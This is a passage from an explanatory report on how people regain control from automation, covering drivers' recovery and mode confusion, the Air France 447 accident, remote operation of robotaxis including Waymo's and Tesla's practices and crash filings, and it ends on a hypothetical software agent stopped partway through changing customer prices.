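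Surprisingly, drivers who had not been playing the game were less steady in their lane for the first few seconds than they were later, and after the short notice they took up to 25 seconds to settle. Drivers who had been playing did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that the game had kept the players alert, or that the other drivers had been turning the wheel to try to disengage the automation before the transfer was complete.

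There may also have been no real difference. With 16 drivers, an effect can easily reach statistical significance in one condition and miss it in another, and lane-keeping averaged over the whole minute did not differ significantly between the conditions.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) used far more data, combining two simulator studies with 30 and 28 drivers and 704 takeovers in all. Participants played a puzzle game on a phone while the car drove through a town, and had five seconds' warning before handling a crossing, a difficult junction, a school area or a parking space. The researchers compared successive short periods after each takeover and counted a measure as stable once it no longer differed significantly from its later values.

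The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road stabilised about two seconds after takeover, pupil size after six, steering variation after eight and speed after eight to ten. Heart rate took more than ten seconds. Skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was still changing in the last observation period, which began 12 seconds after takeover. A driver may therefore control the car steadily while still under stress. Gruden and colleagues suspect that such a driver would cope worse with a second emergency, but they did not test this.

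### Why the published times differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In work reviewed by Gruden and colleagues, Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt in full control. Drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds in three experiments. They may well wait until the car has been steady for a while before saying so.

| Study | Timing starts when | Driving counts as settled when | Time |
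|---|---|---|---|
| Merat and colleagues | Automation switches off | Lane position and steering curves flatten | 35–40 s |
| Pampel and colleagues | Automation switches off | Lane-keeping stops improving between five-second periods | Up to 25 s without the game, no clear trend with it |
| Gruden and colleagues | Driver takes over | Steering variation no longer differs from later periods | About 8 s |
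| Kim and colleagues | Driver takes over | Driver says "stable" | 11.5–28.7 s |

Measuring stabilisation time ideally requires comparing drivers with their own normal manual driving, but none of these criteria does so. A driver whose steering has stopped changing may still be steering worse than usual.

The measured recovery time also depends on the threshold researchers choose. The appendix to *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* lists how much steering variation changed between the two-second periods. About 84 per cent of the total change had happened by the period starting at six seconds, 92 per cent by eight and 98 per cent by ten. For the same drivers, a researcher who required 80 per cent of the change would therefore report a recovery time of six seconds, while one who required 95 per cent would report ten. If researchers use a significance test, a larger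 sample can make recovery appear to take longer because the test can detect smaller differences.

The observation period also limits the recovery time an experiment can detect. In the same appendix, when the researchers used five-second periods, speed counted as stable at eight seconds but was still rising significantly between the periods starting at 10 and 12 seconds. An experiment that stops there would miss a recovery that takes a minute.

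Poor control shows sooner on a bend than on a straight road. On a straight road, a well-aligned car may stay in its lane for several seconds with almost no steering, so an inattentive driver could look steady. On a bend with a radius of 750 metres, a car that carries straight on at 30 metres a second drifts 0.9 metres in about 1.2 seconds, enough to put the motorway car from the earlier example over the line.

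Urgency affects the measured stabilisation time because an emergency requires a large movement of the wheel, and a necessary swerve is hard to distinguish from a clumsy one by measuring steering variation. Kim and colleagues found that drivers took longer to stabilise when the accident was on the road ahead than when it was in the oncoming lane. By contrast, Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study on German motorways in which drivers stabilised within five seconds when no hazard followed the takeover.

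That study also took place in real cars, where drivers feel the vehicle move. Simulators reproduce this feeling imperfectly or not at all, and may exaggerate the effects of automation. In one comparison that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, average takeover time was 1.4 seconds longer in a simulator than on the road. But researchers cannot safely stage the most dangerous takeovers in traffic, so the gap between five seconds on the road and 40 in a simulator is partly due to the road situations being easier.

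### Is there one general recovery time?

Different measures sometimes agree, which is the best argument for a general figure for recovery time. Merat and colleagues found that steering and lane position followed much the same course, including in later manual periods, and suggested that about 40 seconds might count as a "comfortable transition time". Gruden and colleagues note that their result fits another team's finding that the first ten seconds after a takeover request are the most informative. Designers also need a figure to work with. The warnings in the studies that Gruden and colleagues reviewed averaged about six seconds. A driver who takes three seconds to respond and eight more to settle would not be steady until five seconds after such a warning ran out.

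A recovery time that is useful for checking one design does not necessarily apply to drivers in general. Even within the city experiment, it ranged from two seconds to more than 12, depending on the measure. Averages also hide drivers who recover slowly, for whom a 40-second allowance can be too short. Gruden and colleagues describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which about a quarter of drivers, more than five minutes after taking over, were still out of their lane for more than ten seconds in every minute.

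The steering-ratio experiment suggests that drivers may need practice more than time. If they adjust their steering only by feeling how the car responds, they may learn more from ten seconds of bends than from a minute on a straight road. A driver who takes over on a straight road could hold the lane well for a minute and still turn the wheel too far at the first bend.

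## What the operator knows and wrongly believes after taking over

A driver can keep a car in its lane without knowing that a motorcycle is coming up on the right, or that cruise control is still on. The driver will usually notice the motorcycle after looking around for long enough, but may not realize that cruise control is on, because what it does next depends on a software rule that the driver cannot learn by watching the road.

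### How long it takes to see what is around the car

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment on how much of a traffic scene people can take in when time is short. Thirty-four licensed drivers aged 20 to 31 watched animated clips of 1 to 20 seconds, shown from a driver's viewpoint with the mirrors in view. Their car travelled at 28 metres a second in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, with four or six other cars around it. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

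Participants counted the cars more accurately as clips lengthened to about seven seconds, and located them more accurately up to about 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the longest clip. A viewer has to find a car before watching how it moves, and the movement takes time to become noticeable. Some cars travelled only 1.25 metres a second faster or slower than the viewer's car, so their distance from it changed by 1.25 metres in one second and by 25 metres in 20. Participants' eye movements fit this account. Between the second and fourth seconds they looked about equally often at the mirrors and the road ahead, and later they glanced at the mirrors less often.

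A driver who has just taken over often most needs to know how fast other cars are moving. A car 40 metres back in the next lane leaves room to pull out if it is travelling at the driver's own speed, but if it is closing at ten metres a second, it will arrive in four seconds. A driver who remembers only the other car's position cannot tell these situations apart.

Extra viewing stopped helping after seven and 12 seconds, but participants' picture of the scene was not necessarily accurate by then. In some ways, these figures probably understate how long real drivers need. The participants were already watching the screen when each clip began, had nothing else to do, and knew that Lu would test them. None of the other cars changed lane or speed. However, participants had to reproduce the scene from memory, while a driver can look again.

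People were also poor judges of whether they had seen enough. Participants who felt the clips gave them enough time were no more accurate than those who felt rushed. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they thought they could safely take over. They generally needed about 12 seconds, but some pressed after three.

A second experiment added a hazard. Thirty-two people watched similar clips of driving at 100 km/h, and in some of them the car ahead braked to a standstill. By the end of those clips it was about 20 metres away, too close to avoid by braking. In some scenes, a car alongside blocked one of the escape routes. Participants chose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing, and then rebuilt the scene.

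The hazard made little difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips, where they remembered less, probably because they were looking at the stationary car instead of the rear-view mirror. Knowing where the cars were was only part of choosing the right escape. Participants who rebuilt the traffic more accurately were only somewhat more likely to choose correctly, and even after nine seconds of viewing, participants chose correctly in only 75 per cent of the hazardous scenes. They also had up to five seconds to choose, whereas a real driver 20 metres from a stationary car at that speed would have less than one.

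### Where drivers look once they are driving

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) shows what people do when they have a car to drive, unlike laboratory viewers, who look around because they have been asked to. Researchers analysed data from 87 people in driving simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while the participant watched a film, played Tetris, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn, or did nothing. It then issued a takeover request. In one scenario, the car was approaching roadworks at 68 mph and the driver had to slow down. In another, a traffic jam was clearing and the driver had to speed up.

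The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping give the driver ten seconds to respond. The researchers did not mention this limit to participants, who had up to 30 seconds and took over when they felt ready and safe. On average, participants took a little over three seconds when they had no other activity and about five when using a handheld phone. Individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. At three to five seconds, the reconstructions by Lu's viewers were still noticeably less accurate than their best, so most of these drivers took control with an incomplete picture and had to fill it in while driving.

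They made little use of the mirrors to do so. Between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, participants looked at the road for 22 to 24 seconds on average, and at the speedometer for just under two. They looked at the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second and at the rear-view mirror for a quarter. Five people apparently never looked at either mirror in any trial. The researchers did not track the left-hand mirror separately, but even if every glance they classed as "other areas" had gone to it, that would have added less than half a second.

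These figures do not show that automation caused the neglect, because there was no run of ordinary manual driving to compare them with. The scenarios also required drivers to change speed, not lanes, so the mirrors mattered less than they would in a swerve.

The change of speed tested whether drivers had understood why the car had handed over. At UCL, 16.6 per cent of participants failed to reach the target speed within 30 seconds, compared with 10.4 per cent at Loughborough. Those who slowed down for the roadworks took an average of 14 to 19 seconds at UCL, depending on the activity, but only three to five at Loughborough. The researchers suggest that the simulators or the methods of taking over may explain the gap. Distraction does not seem to explain it, because UCL participants who had been doing nothing took 18.9 seconds, almost exactly as long as those who had been playing Tetris. The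 times depend too much on the site to serve as a general estimate of how long drivers take to understand a handover.

Some participants started driving before they had finished with the other activity. More than 90 per cent of the magazine readers put the magazine away first, but at both sites fewer than half of those watching a film on a phone in a cradle stopped it. The researchers point out that this makes a quick takeover hard to interpret, since the driver may have saved time by leaving the film running. Yet participants' ratings of their awareness did not differ significantly between activities. As in Lu's experiment, how much people thought they knew was a poor indicator of how well they were doing.

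### What drivers think the car is still doing

Beliefs about the machine are harder to observe, because a driver who is wrong about cruise control may look exactly like one who is right until the car does something unexpected. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) therefore surveyed 838 licensed drivers online, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each respondent considered seven situations, in which a driver using partial or conditional automation braked, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator, or a car with conditional automation asked the driver to take over. For each situation, respondents said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the steering.

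The table gives the percentage who answered "the driver".

| What happened | Speed, partial | Distance, partial | Steering, partial | Speed, conditional | Distance, conditional | Steering, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver pressed the brake | 87.4 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 51.9 |
| Driver turned the wheel | 46.1 | 47.1 | 93.9 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 85.4 |
| Driver pressed the accelerator | 86.4 | 73.0 | 44.4 | 82.3 | 67.3 | 40.8 |
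| Car issued a takeover request | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | Over 90 | Over 90 | Over 90 |

Respondents mostly agreed about who would control the function the driver had just operated, but disagreed about the other functions. Nearly everyone thought that a driver who turns the wheel of a partly automated car is then steering it, while 46.1 per cent thought the driver would also control the speed and the rest thought the car would. They were almost as evenly divided about who would steer after the driver pressed the accelerator.

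To compare these answers with real cars, Kim and colleagues checked the owner's manuals for one model from each of nine brands: Audi, Honda, Hyundai, Kia, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla, Toyota and Volvo. Braking switched off adaptive cruise control in all nine but lane keeping in only five. Turning the wheel switched off lane keeping in five and cruise control in none. Pressing the accelerator left cruise control on in about half the brands, and some of the others switched it off only after a long press.

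So nearly half the respondents were wrong about what happens to speed after a steering override, whichever of these cars they had in mind. Suppose cruise control is holding a car behind a slow van, and the driver steers into an empty lane. A driver who thinks steering has cancelled cruise control will be surprised when the car accelerates towards its set speed.

The rarer errors may be more dangerous. 15.2 per cent thought the car would still keep its distance from the vehicle ahead after the driver braked, although all nine brands would have stopped doing so. 23.1 per cent thought it would still steer, which would be wrong for five of the nine. These people are the most likely to wait for the car to act when it will not, like the driver in the motorway example who loosened their grip after the swerve.

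Respondents were more inclined to leave tasks to the car in conditional automation than in partial automation. The share answering "the driver" was about eight percentage points lower on average across the nine comparable questions, and 25 points lower for steering after braking. In partial automation, more than 99 per cent said they would keep their hands on the wheel after any override. In conditional automation, 34 per cent said they would not do so after braking, and 40 per cent said they would not after pressing the accelerator. Kim and colleagues suggest that respondents expected conditional automation to keep operating because they saw it as more advanced.

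Respondents gave much clearer answers about what happens after a takeover request. Over 90 per cent said the driver would then control everything, and 95 per cent said they would have their hands on the wheel. But they were less sure how to accept control. When they could choose more than one method, 73 per cent chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55 per cent pressing the brake, 46 per cent turning the wheel and 34 per cent pressing a button. If a car accepts only one of these methods, many drivers could use another and wrongly believe they had taken over.

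### How much the survey proves

The near-even splits could come from drivers guessing between two options, rather than from half firmly believing one thing and half the other. Kim and colleagues argue against guessing because fewer than three per cent of answers were "I don't know", which they take as a sign of confidence. This is weak evidence, because people filling in an online form often pick an answer when they are unsure, and nobody asked these respondents how certain they were.

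Only 435 of the 838 participants had used adaptive cruise control, and only 229 had used both it and lane keeping. The published results do not compare users with non-users, so it is unclear whether driving a car with these features corrects the errors. Hardly anyone could have used conditional automation, because cars with it were not widely on sale.

Another problem is that the survey's introduction stated that a driver's actions may disengage the automation, meaning that it is "turned off". Anyone who took this literally should have answered "the driver" to every question. The wording may therefore have inflated the 46.1 per cent who thought the driver would control speed after turning the wheel. Respondents who expected the car to keep working did so despite the introduction, so more people may expect too much of the car after braking than the survey found.

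It was also unclear which moment the questions referred to. In a car whose lane keeping returns when the driver stops steering, the right answer changes from "the driver" during the swerve to "the car" a few seconds later. The answer for speed changes in the same way when a driver presses the accelerator to overtake and then releases it. Some respondents evidently had the later moment in mind, since 23 per cent said they would not have their hands on the wheel after turning it in conditional automation. The 93.9 per cent who said the driver steers after a steering override may therefore include people who expect the car to take the steering back.

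Lane-keeping systems also differ in how much they steer. Kim and colleagues note that many only assist a driver who still does most of the steering, so "the driver" can be a fair answer even while lane keeping is on. The mismatch with the brands is therefore clearest for speed and distance, which cruise control handles by itself.

For these reasons, the percentages are a poor estimate of how often confusion occurs on the road. The more reliable finding is that people readily connect a control with the function it directly affects but have no shared expectation about the other functions, which is unsurprising given how much the nine brands differ.

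### Confusion in moving cars

Drivers make similar mistakes in real cars, even with a display that shows the mode. In on-road studies, Endsley (2017), Banks and colleagues (2018) and Wilson and colleagues (2020) found drivers who did not know which functions were active after a change of mode. Some drivers in the Wilson study thought the car was driving when they were responsible for the main driving tasks. Some in the Banks study failed to engage an Autopilot feature properly and misunderstood its state.

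In an older simulator experiment by Furukawa and colleagues (2003), some participants predicted that the car would not accelerate even though adaptive cruise control was on. This is the closest match to the survey's most common error, and it is some evidence that the questionnaire alone did not produce that error.

In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) watched 16 people drive a Volvo XC90 on a public highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, partial automation and conditional automation, which a driver hidden in the back seat simulated. The participants all used adaptive cruise control regularly, and the researchers explained both systems to them just before the drive. Each drive lasted about 45 minutes, including around eight minutes of conditional automation and four requests to take over.

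Even so, participants accidentally switched off partial automation, lost track of the current mode, and were confused about the mode after leaving conditional automation. The design of the controls helped make these errors possible. The same button turned partial automation on and off, while leaving conditional automation required a long press on two buttons at once. If the car could not detect the lane markings, partial automation kept controlling the speed but stopped steering, so a driver could know that partial automation was on without realizing that the car was no longer steering.

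Sixteen drivers are too few to estimate how common these errors are. The participants were also new to the car, and a person who drives the same vehicle every day would presumably learn some of its rules. For safety, the researchers told participants not to use the brake or steering wheel to leave conditional automation, so the drive did not test the overrides that survey respondents disagreed about most.

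Having more than one level of automation in the same car may add to the confusion. Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) found more mode errors when driving alternated between partial and conditional automation than when it used only partial automation. Drivers can also know the mode but misunderstand their own job in it. In an earlier field trial with a hidden driver, Novakazi and colleagues interviewed participants who had used partial automation. The system had performed so well that some wrongly concluded they were no longer responsible for driving. A clearer mode icon would not have corrected this belief, because they already knew which mode the car was in.

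### Why surprise makes a wrong belief last

A wrong belief about the machine often does no harm until the machine follows its own rule instead of the one the driver expects. The driver then has to work out what has happened while dealing with it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck*, describe why this is difficult. People interpret events through a frame, a working explanation that tells them what to look for and what should come next. When something does not fit the frame, they are surprised and must find a new one. This takes mental effort, but stress draws attention to whatever is most striking or threatening and leaves less for the search. Someone staring at one odd reading may overlook the other readings that would explain it.

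Startle, unlike surprise, is a brief reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. It can occur even when the person knows exactly what has happened. It fades quickly, while surprise can last until the person finds an explanation that fits.

A stationary car ahead drew viewers' attention away from the mirror in Lu's one-second clips, which is a small version of this narrowing. The effect largely disappeared in clips of three seconds or more. But those viewers only had to remember a scene, and they could tell at once what the hazard was. A person who does not understand the hazard also has to work out what it is.

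To test how surprise affects trained people, Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots recover from an aerodynamic stall in a simulator. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. Lack of skill cannot fully explain this difficulty, since the same pilots were tested in both conditions.

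The experiment was small and covered only one kind of emergency. It may also understate the effect, because pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong and that it cannot hurt them.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. According to the BEA's final report of 2012, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected when the measured speeds became unreliable, and the crew had to take over without warning and fly by hand at night and at high altitude. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

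The flight recorders provide this sequence:

| Time since autopilot disconnection | What the recorders captured |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. One copilot says he has the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions "alternate law" |
| 31 s | The airspeed on the left-hand display becomes valid again |
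| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The thrust goes to maximum, and the copilot flying keeps making nose-up inputs |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. Within seconds the stall warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 1 min 57 s | The copilot flying says he has no more displays |
| About 2 min 12 s | He makes nose-down inputs. The speeds become valid again and the stall warning returns |
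| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

The copilot first responded almost immediately, so this would have looked like a good recovery if measured by takeover time. But his inputs put the aircraft into a climb, and it lost speed as it rose. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, to about 38,000 feet. It began to stall around the time the continuous warning sounded, less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

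The aircraft had switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the flight-control computers no longer prevent the pilot from stalling it, although they do in normal flight. The computers still trimmed the aircraft. As the copilot held the nose up, the horizontal stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight. Because the stabiliser moved in line with his inputs, rather than against them as at Nagoya, he felt no growing resistance that could have alerted him to the movement.

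The stall warning then became misleading. It treated the measured angle of the airflow as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. Deep in the stall, the measured speed dropped below this limit and the warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. To anyone who did not know this rule, lowering the nose would have seemed to be causing the problem.

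The BEA inferred that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, since none of them identified a stall aloud and they never carried out a sustained recovery. The recorders do not show what the crew thought, but the inference is strong because it rests on both their words and more than three minutes of control inputs.

The copilot flying probably suspected that the aircraft was going too fast. Shortly after saying that he had no displays, he said he had the impression of a "crazy speed", and the speed brakes extended. The noise of the air could have encouraged this suspicion. But a remark and an action a few seconds apart do not show that he believed this throughout. The BEA also thought that the flight director, whose bars disappeared and reappeared, may have prompted some of the nose-up inputs by indicating a climb, but the recordings do not show whether he was following it.

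It is also unclear whether he thought the aircraft would still protect him from a stall. He was struggling to level the wings when his colleague mentioned alternate law, 11 seconds into the emergency, and he may not have worked out that this meant the nose-up limit was gone.

The BEA considered that surprise at the disconnection contributed to the copilot's first large inputs and to the crew's failure to understand what followed. This fits what Landman and colleagues found, but the effect of surprise in this accident cannot be separated from the effects of limited training in high-altitude manual flying, confusing displays and poor communication between the pilots.

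The other two men also did not know what the copilot who was flying was doing with his sidestick. Each pilot on an A330 has a small sidestick, and moving one does not move the other. Less than a minute before impact, when his colleague told him to climb, the copilot replied that he had been holding the nose fully up for some time. The captain immediately told him not to climb.

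## Taking over from a distance or part-way through a task

The captain of Air France 447 came back to the cockpit after the stall had begun, and his two colleagues could not tell him what had happened. Someone who takes over a robotaxi from an office, or stops a software agent halfway through a job, is usually in a similar position. They did not see how the situation arose, and they know about it mostly from what the machine shows them.

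### How a remote takeover proceeds

In *remote driving*, a person at a control station steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle over a mobile network. In *remote assistance*, the person only gives the vehicle information or advice, and its software keeps driving. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence, based on interviews with experts. When a vehicle cannot continue, it alerts the operator while performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the roadside. The operator connects and assesses the situation. Once the vehicle has reached a safe state, the operator takes over and chooses between remote driving and remote assistance. After handing control back, the operator watches the vehicle drive itself in case something goes wrong, then disconnects.

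A remote operator has more time than the driver on the motorway because the vehicle normally stops first. This is usually enough time to locate the surrounding cars as well as Lu's viewers did at their best. But some of what the operator needs to know may no longer be visible. Suppose a car has stopped because a cyclist, who is now hidden behind a parked van, passed close to it. A person in the driver's seat would remember the cyclist, but an operator who connects 20 seconds later would see an empty road. In a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to build up situation awareness, Mutzenich (2022) assumed from the start that they will inevitably have less of it than someone in the vehicle.

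Mode confusion can also occur during this sequence. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* raises but does not answer the question of whether the operator has to request control or the vehicle enters teleoperation mode by itself and waits for commands. If the vehicle switches by itself, an operator who is still looking around may already be responsible for it without realising it.

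*What is worse than a back seat driver* criticises the assumption that a remote operator can simply replace a standby driver in the car. It mentions commercial plans for one operator to supervise more than 30 vehicles. Nobody can follow 30 video feeds closely, so such an operator would be out of the loop for almost every vehicle that needed help.

### Driving through a delay

Remote drivers see the road after a delay, and the car receives their commands after a further delay. If the video takes 150 milliseconds to arrive and the commands take another 150 to reach the car, even an instant reaction takes effect 0.3 seconds after the event. In that time the car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nine metres at motorway speed.

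Researchers disagree about how much delay a remote driver can manage. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) summarizes earlier studies, some of which found that delays above 170 milliseconds harmed performance. Other researchers considered 250 or 300 milliseconds manageable, or even 500 for simple tasks at low speed. They agree only that continuous driving becomes impossible above about 700 milliseconds.

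A working system can exceed that figure. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) analysed about 250 seconds of remote driving and found that the car usually followed steering commands quickly but sometimes took up to 750 milliseconds. Both the network and the steering mechanism contributed to this delay, so a faster connection would not remove all of it. The researchers considered the system safe below 20 km/h, but they based this on the steering record and did not test it with obstacles. At 20 km/h, a car travels more than four metres in 750 milliseconds.

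Operators may also fail to recognise a delay. Jernberg and Andersson combined three simulator experiments in which 114 people drove through a town and along country roads, with hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The delay varied between laps, from less than 90 milliseconds to as much as 289, but the researchers told only 26 participants about it. Only three of the other 88 mentioned a delay, and two of them competed in online racing. Others noticed that something was different and blamed stiff brakes, a sensitive steering wheel or their own tiredness. Participants whose delay got shorter from lap to lap tended to attribute the change to their own learning.

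A remote driver who blames late braking on their own tiredness has no reason to report a bad connection. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants, where an operator may be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from the equipment or from their own last correction.

However, the participants who did not know about the delay drove about as well as those who did, so people can adapt to a delay without identifying it. Repeating the course made it easier for them to adapt. Many participants said that knowing where the hazards were affected them more than anything else, and a remote operator who connects to a stranded car does not know where they are. In a fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real car on a test track from a control station 36 kilometres away, with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. Most noticed a change at the longest delay, but one could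 not tell any of the laps apart.

### What the operator cannot see or feel

A remote driver also can't feel the forces that a driver in the car relies on. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) lists acceleration, speed, road gradient and the feel of the pedals among the things that are very hard to judge from a distance. According to DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology compared driving in the car with remote driving, with and without a seat that moved with the car. In slow driving, remote drivers performed significantly worse, and the moving seat made no measurable difference. DLR's announcement gives no figures for how much worse they performed.

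Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, analysed a larger sample of 14,292 kilometres driven in Las Vegas by 25 trainee remote drivers. The trainees worked for Vay, a remote-driving company that also employs Hans. All had at least two years' ordinary driving experience. They drove in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, with a safety driver in the car.

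The safety driver took control because of a trainee's mistake 183 times, or about once every 78 kilometres. Most of the mistakes were mild. In 104 cases, the worst likely result was that another road user would have had to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or that the trainee would have committed a minor offence such as not stopping at a stop sign. The researchers saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two cases.

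Interventions were most frequent during a trainee's first 200 kilometres, when typical mistakes included braking late for signs and reacting late to other road users. The improvement levelled off after 400 to 500 kilometres. In a survey of 19 of the company's remote drivers, the most common challenge was braking, which 11 named. The control station displays braking and acceleration forces on screen because remote drivers can't feel them. Experienced drivers had also developed habits that made feeling the forces less important, such as releasing the accelerator a few metres before they thought they needed to brake.

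These trainees drove continuously, so the figures do not measure how well a person performs in the first seconds after taking over a stranded car. The researchers also did not compare them with people driving the same streets from inside a car. But the learning curve should concern companies whose staff drive only in emergencies. An operator who moves stuck cars 50 metres at a time would need 8,000 rescues to cover 400 kilometres, unless most of the practice came from training.

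A remote operator's view is sometimes as good as a driver's, or better. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), 37 people assisted an automated vehicle at a simulated city junction. They saw the scene from the driver's position, from directly above, or from above and behind the vehicle. Some trials had fog, and in some the display drew boxes around relevant road users, using data from the vehicle's other sensors. The camera position affected how long people took to decide, but the best position depended on the scene. The boxes helped make up for the fog.

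The boxes outlining objects on a remote operator's screen are an aid that a driver looking through a windscreen doesn't have, but they can show only what the vehicle has detected. If the vehicle has stopped because its software misread the scene, the boxes may show the operator the same mistake.

### Advising a vehicle without driving it

Robotaxi companies differ in how much control they give their remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven US operators of automated vehicles to ask about this. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can offer information and advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Most of the others described a similar arrangement.

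According to Waymo's reply, dated 17 February, when a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request for advice to remote staff and remains in control while it waits. A staff member might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The software checks the suggestion against the current surroundings and can reject it. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software resolves most requests before an answer arrives. About 70 staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. They do not continuously watch any of the cars.

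Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. These delays would matter a great deal to a remote driver but matter less to an adviser, because the car brakes and avoids collisions by itself.

Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can move it forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it is out of the way. Waymo said it had never used this tool outside training.

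Under this arrangement nobody has to regain steady control of the steering, but the adviser still has only seconds to form a correct picture of the scene. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, US accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The senator's office concluded that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It also said that delay or the lack of a US driving licence might have contributed, but gave no evidence of either.

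The doubt about whether software can ignore bad advice seems justified. It can reject a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected, but it requests help when it is uncertain, and it may then have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

### Three crashes with a remote driver in control

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. In its reply to the senator, dated 26 March 2026, Tesla said that operators may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

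By the summer of 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes all three, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces the filing for the second. In these filings, ADS stands for "automated driving system".

| | Austin, July 2025 | Austin, January 2026 | Houston, May 2026 |
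|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the takeover | The car would not go forward, and the safety monitor asked for help | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | The car had stopped on a dead-end street |
| What the car hit | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | A temporary barricade at a construction site | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope |
| Speed | 8 mph | 9 mph | 2 mph |
| Coding of the driver | Blank or an in-vehicle operator, by Electrek's account | "None" | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |
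| Coding of the automation | Filed as an ADS crash | "Verified Engaged", ADS | Filed as an ADS crash |

According to the narrative in the January filing, the operator took over while the automated system was stopped, then drove straight ahead into the barricade. Yet the coded fields list the automation as engaged and the driver as "None", which may be how the database displays a blank. Anyone who sorted crashes by those fields alone would probably blame the automation for a collision that happened under human control. For the Houston crash, Tesla coded the driver as remote for the first time in 22 ADS crash reports.

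The accounts also differ about the safety monitors in the Austin cars. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places a monitor behind the wheel in both crashes, while the January filing records only that one was present. A monitor in the driver's seat could have braked, but one in the passenger seat might not have been able to.

All three cars were within Tesla's 10 mph limit, which probably kept the damage small but did not prevent them from hitting fixed objects. The published narratives do not give the delay, the camera view or how long the operator looked before moving off, so the cause could be any of the difficulties that remote drivers face, or ordinary carelessness. A driver in the car might also have missed a hidden stump.

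Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is true of any set of crash reports, because takeovers that go well do not appear in them. Calculating a crash rate requires the total number of remote takeovers, which Tesla has not published. The senator had asked how often remote sessions occur, and all seven companies declined to say. Tesla's reply also left out his question about crashes in which remote staff played a part, although both Austin crashes had already happened.

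### What a stopped software agent leaves behind

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by editing files, running commands and using other programs. Stopping an agent is an intervention, and typing into a file it is editing is an override. The user may have been away for an hour while it worked, which puts them in much the same position as a remote operator looking at a stationary car. But unlike the car's motion, the effects of an agent's work can continue to spread after the agent stops.

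Suppose a small company asks an agent to raise the monthly price for its 200 customers from £10 to £12. For each customer, the agent changes the price in a database and queues an email in a separate mail program. It has also scheduled the new charges for midnight. The user, who meant to set the price at £11, notices the mistake and presses stop. By then the agent has changed 120 records and queued 120 emails, 80 of which have gone out.

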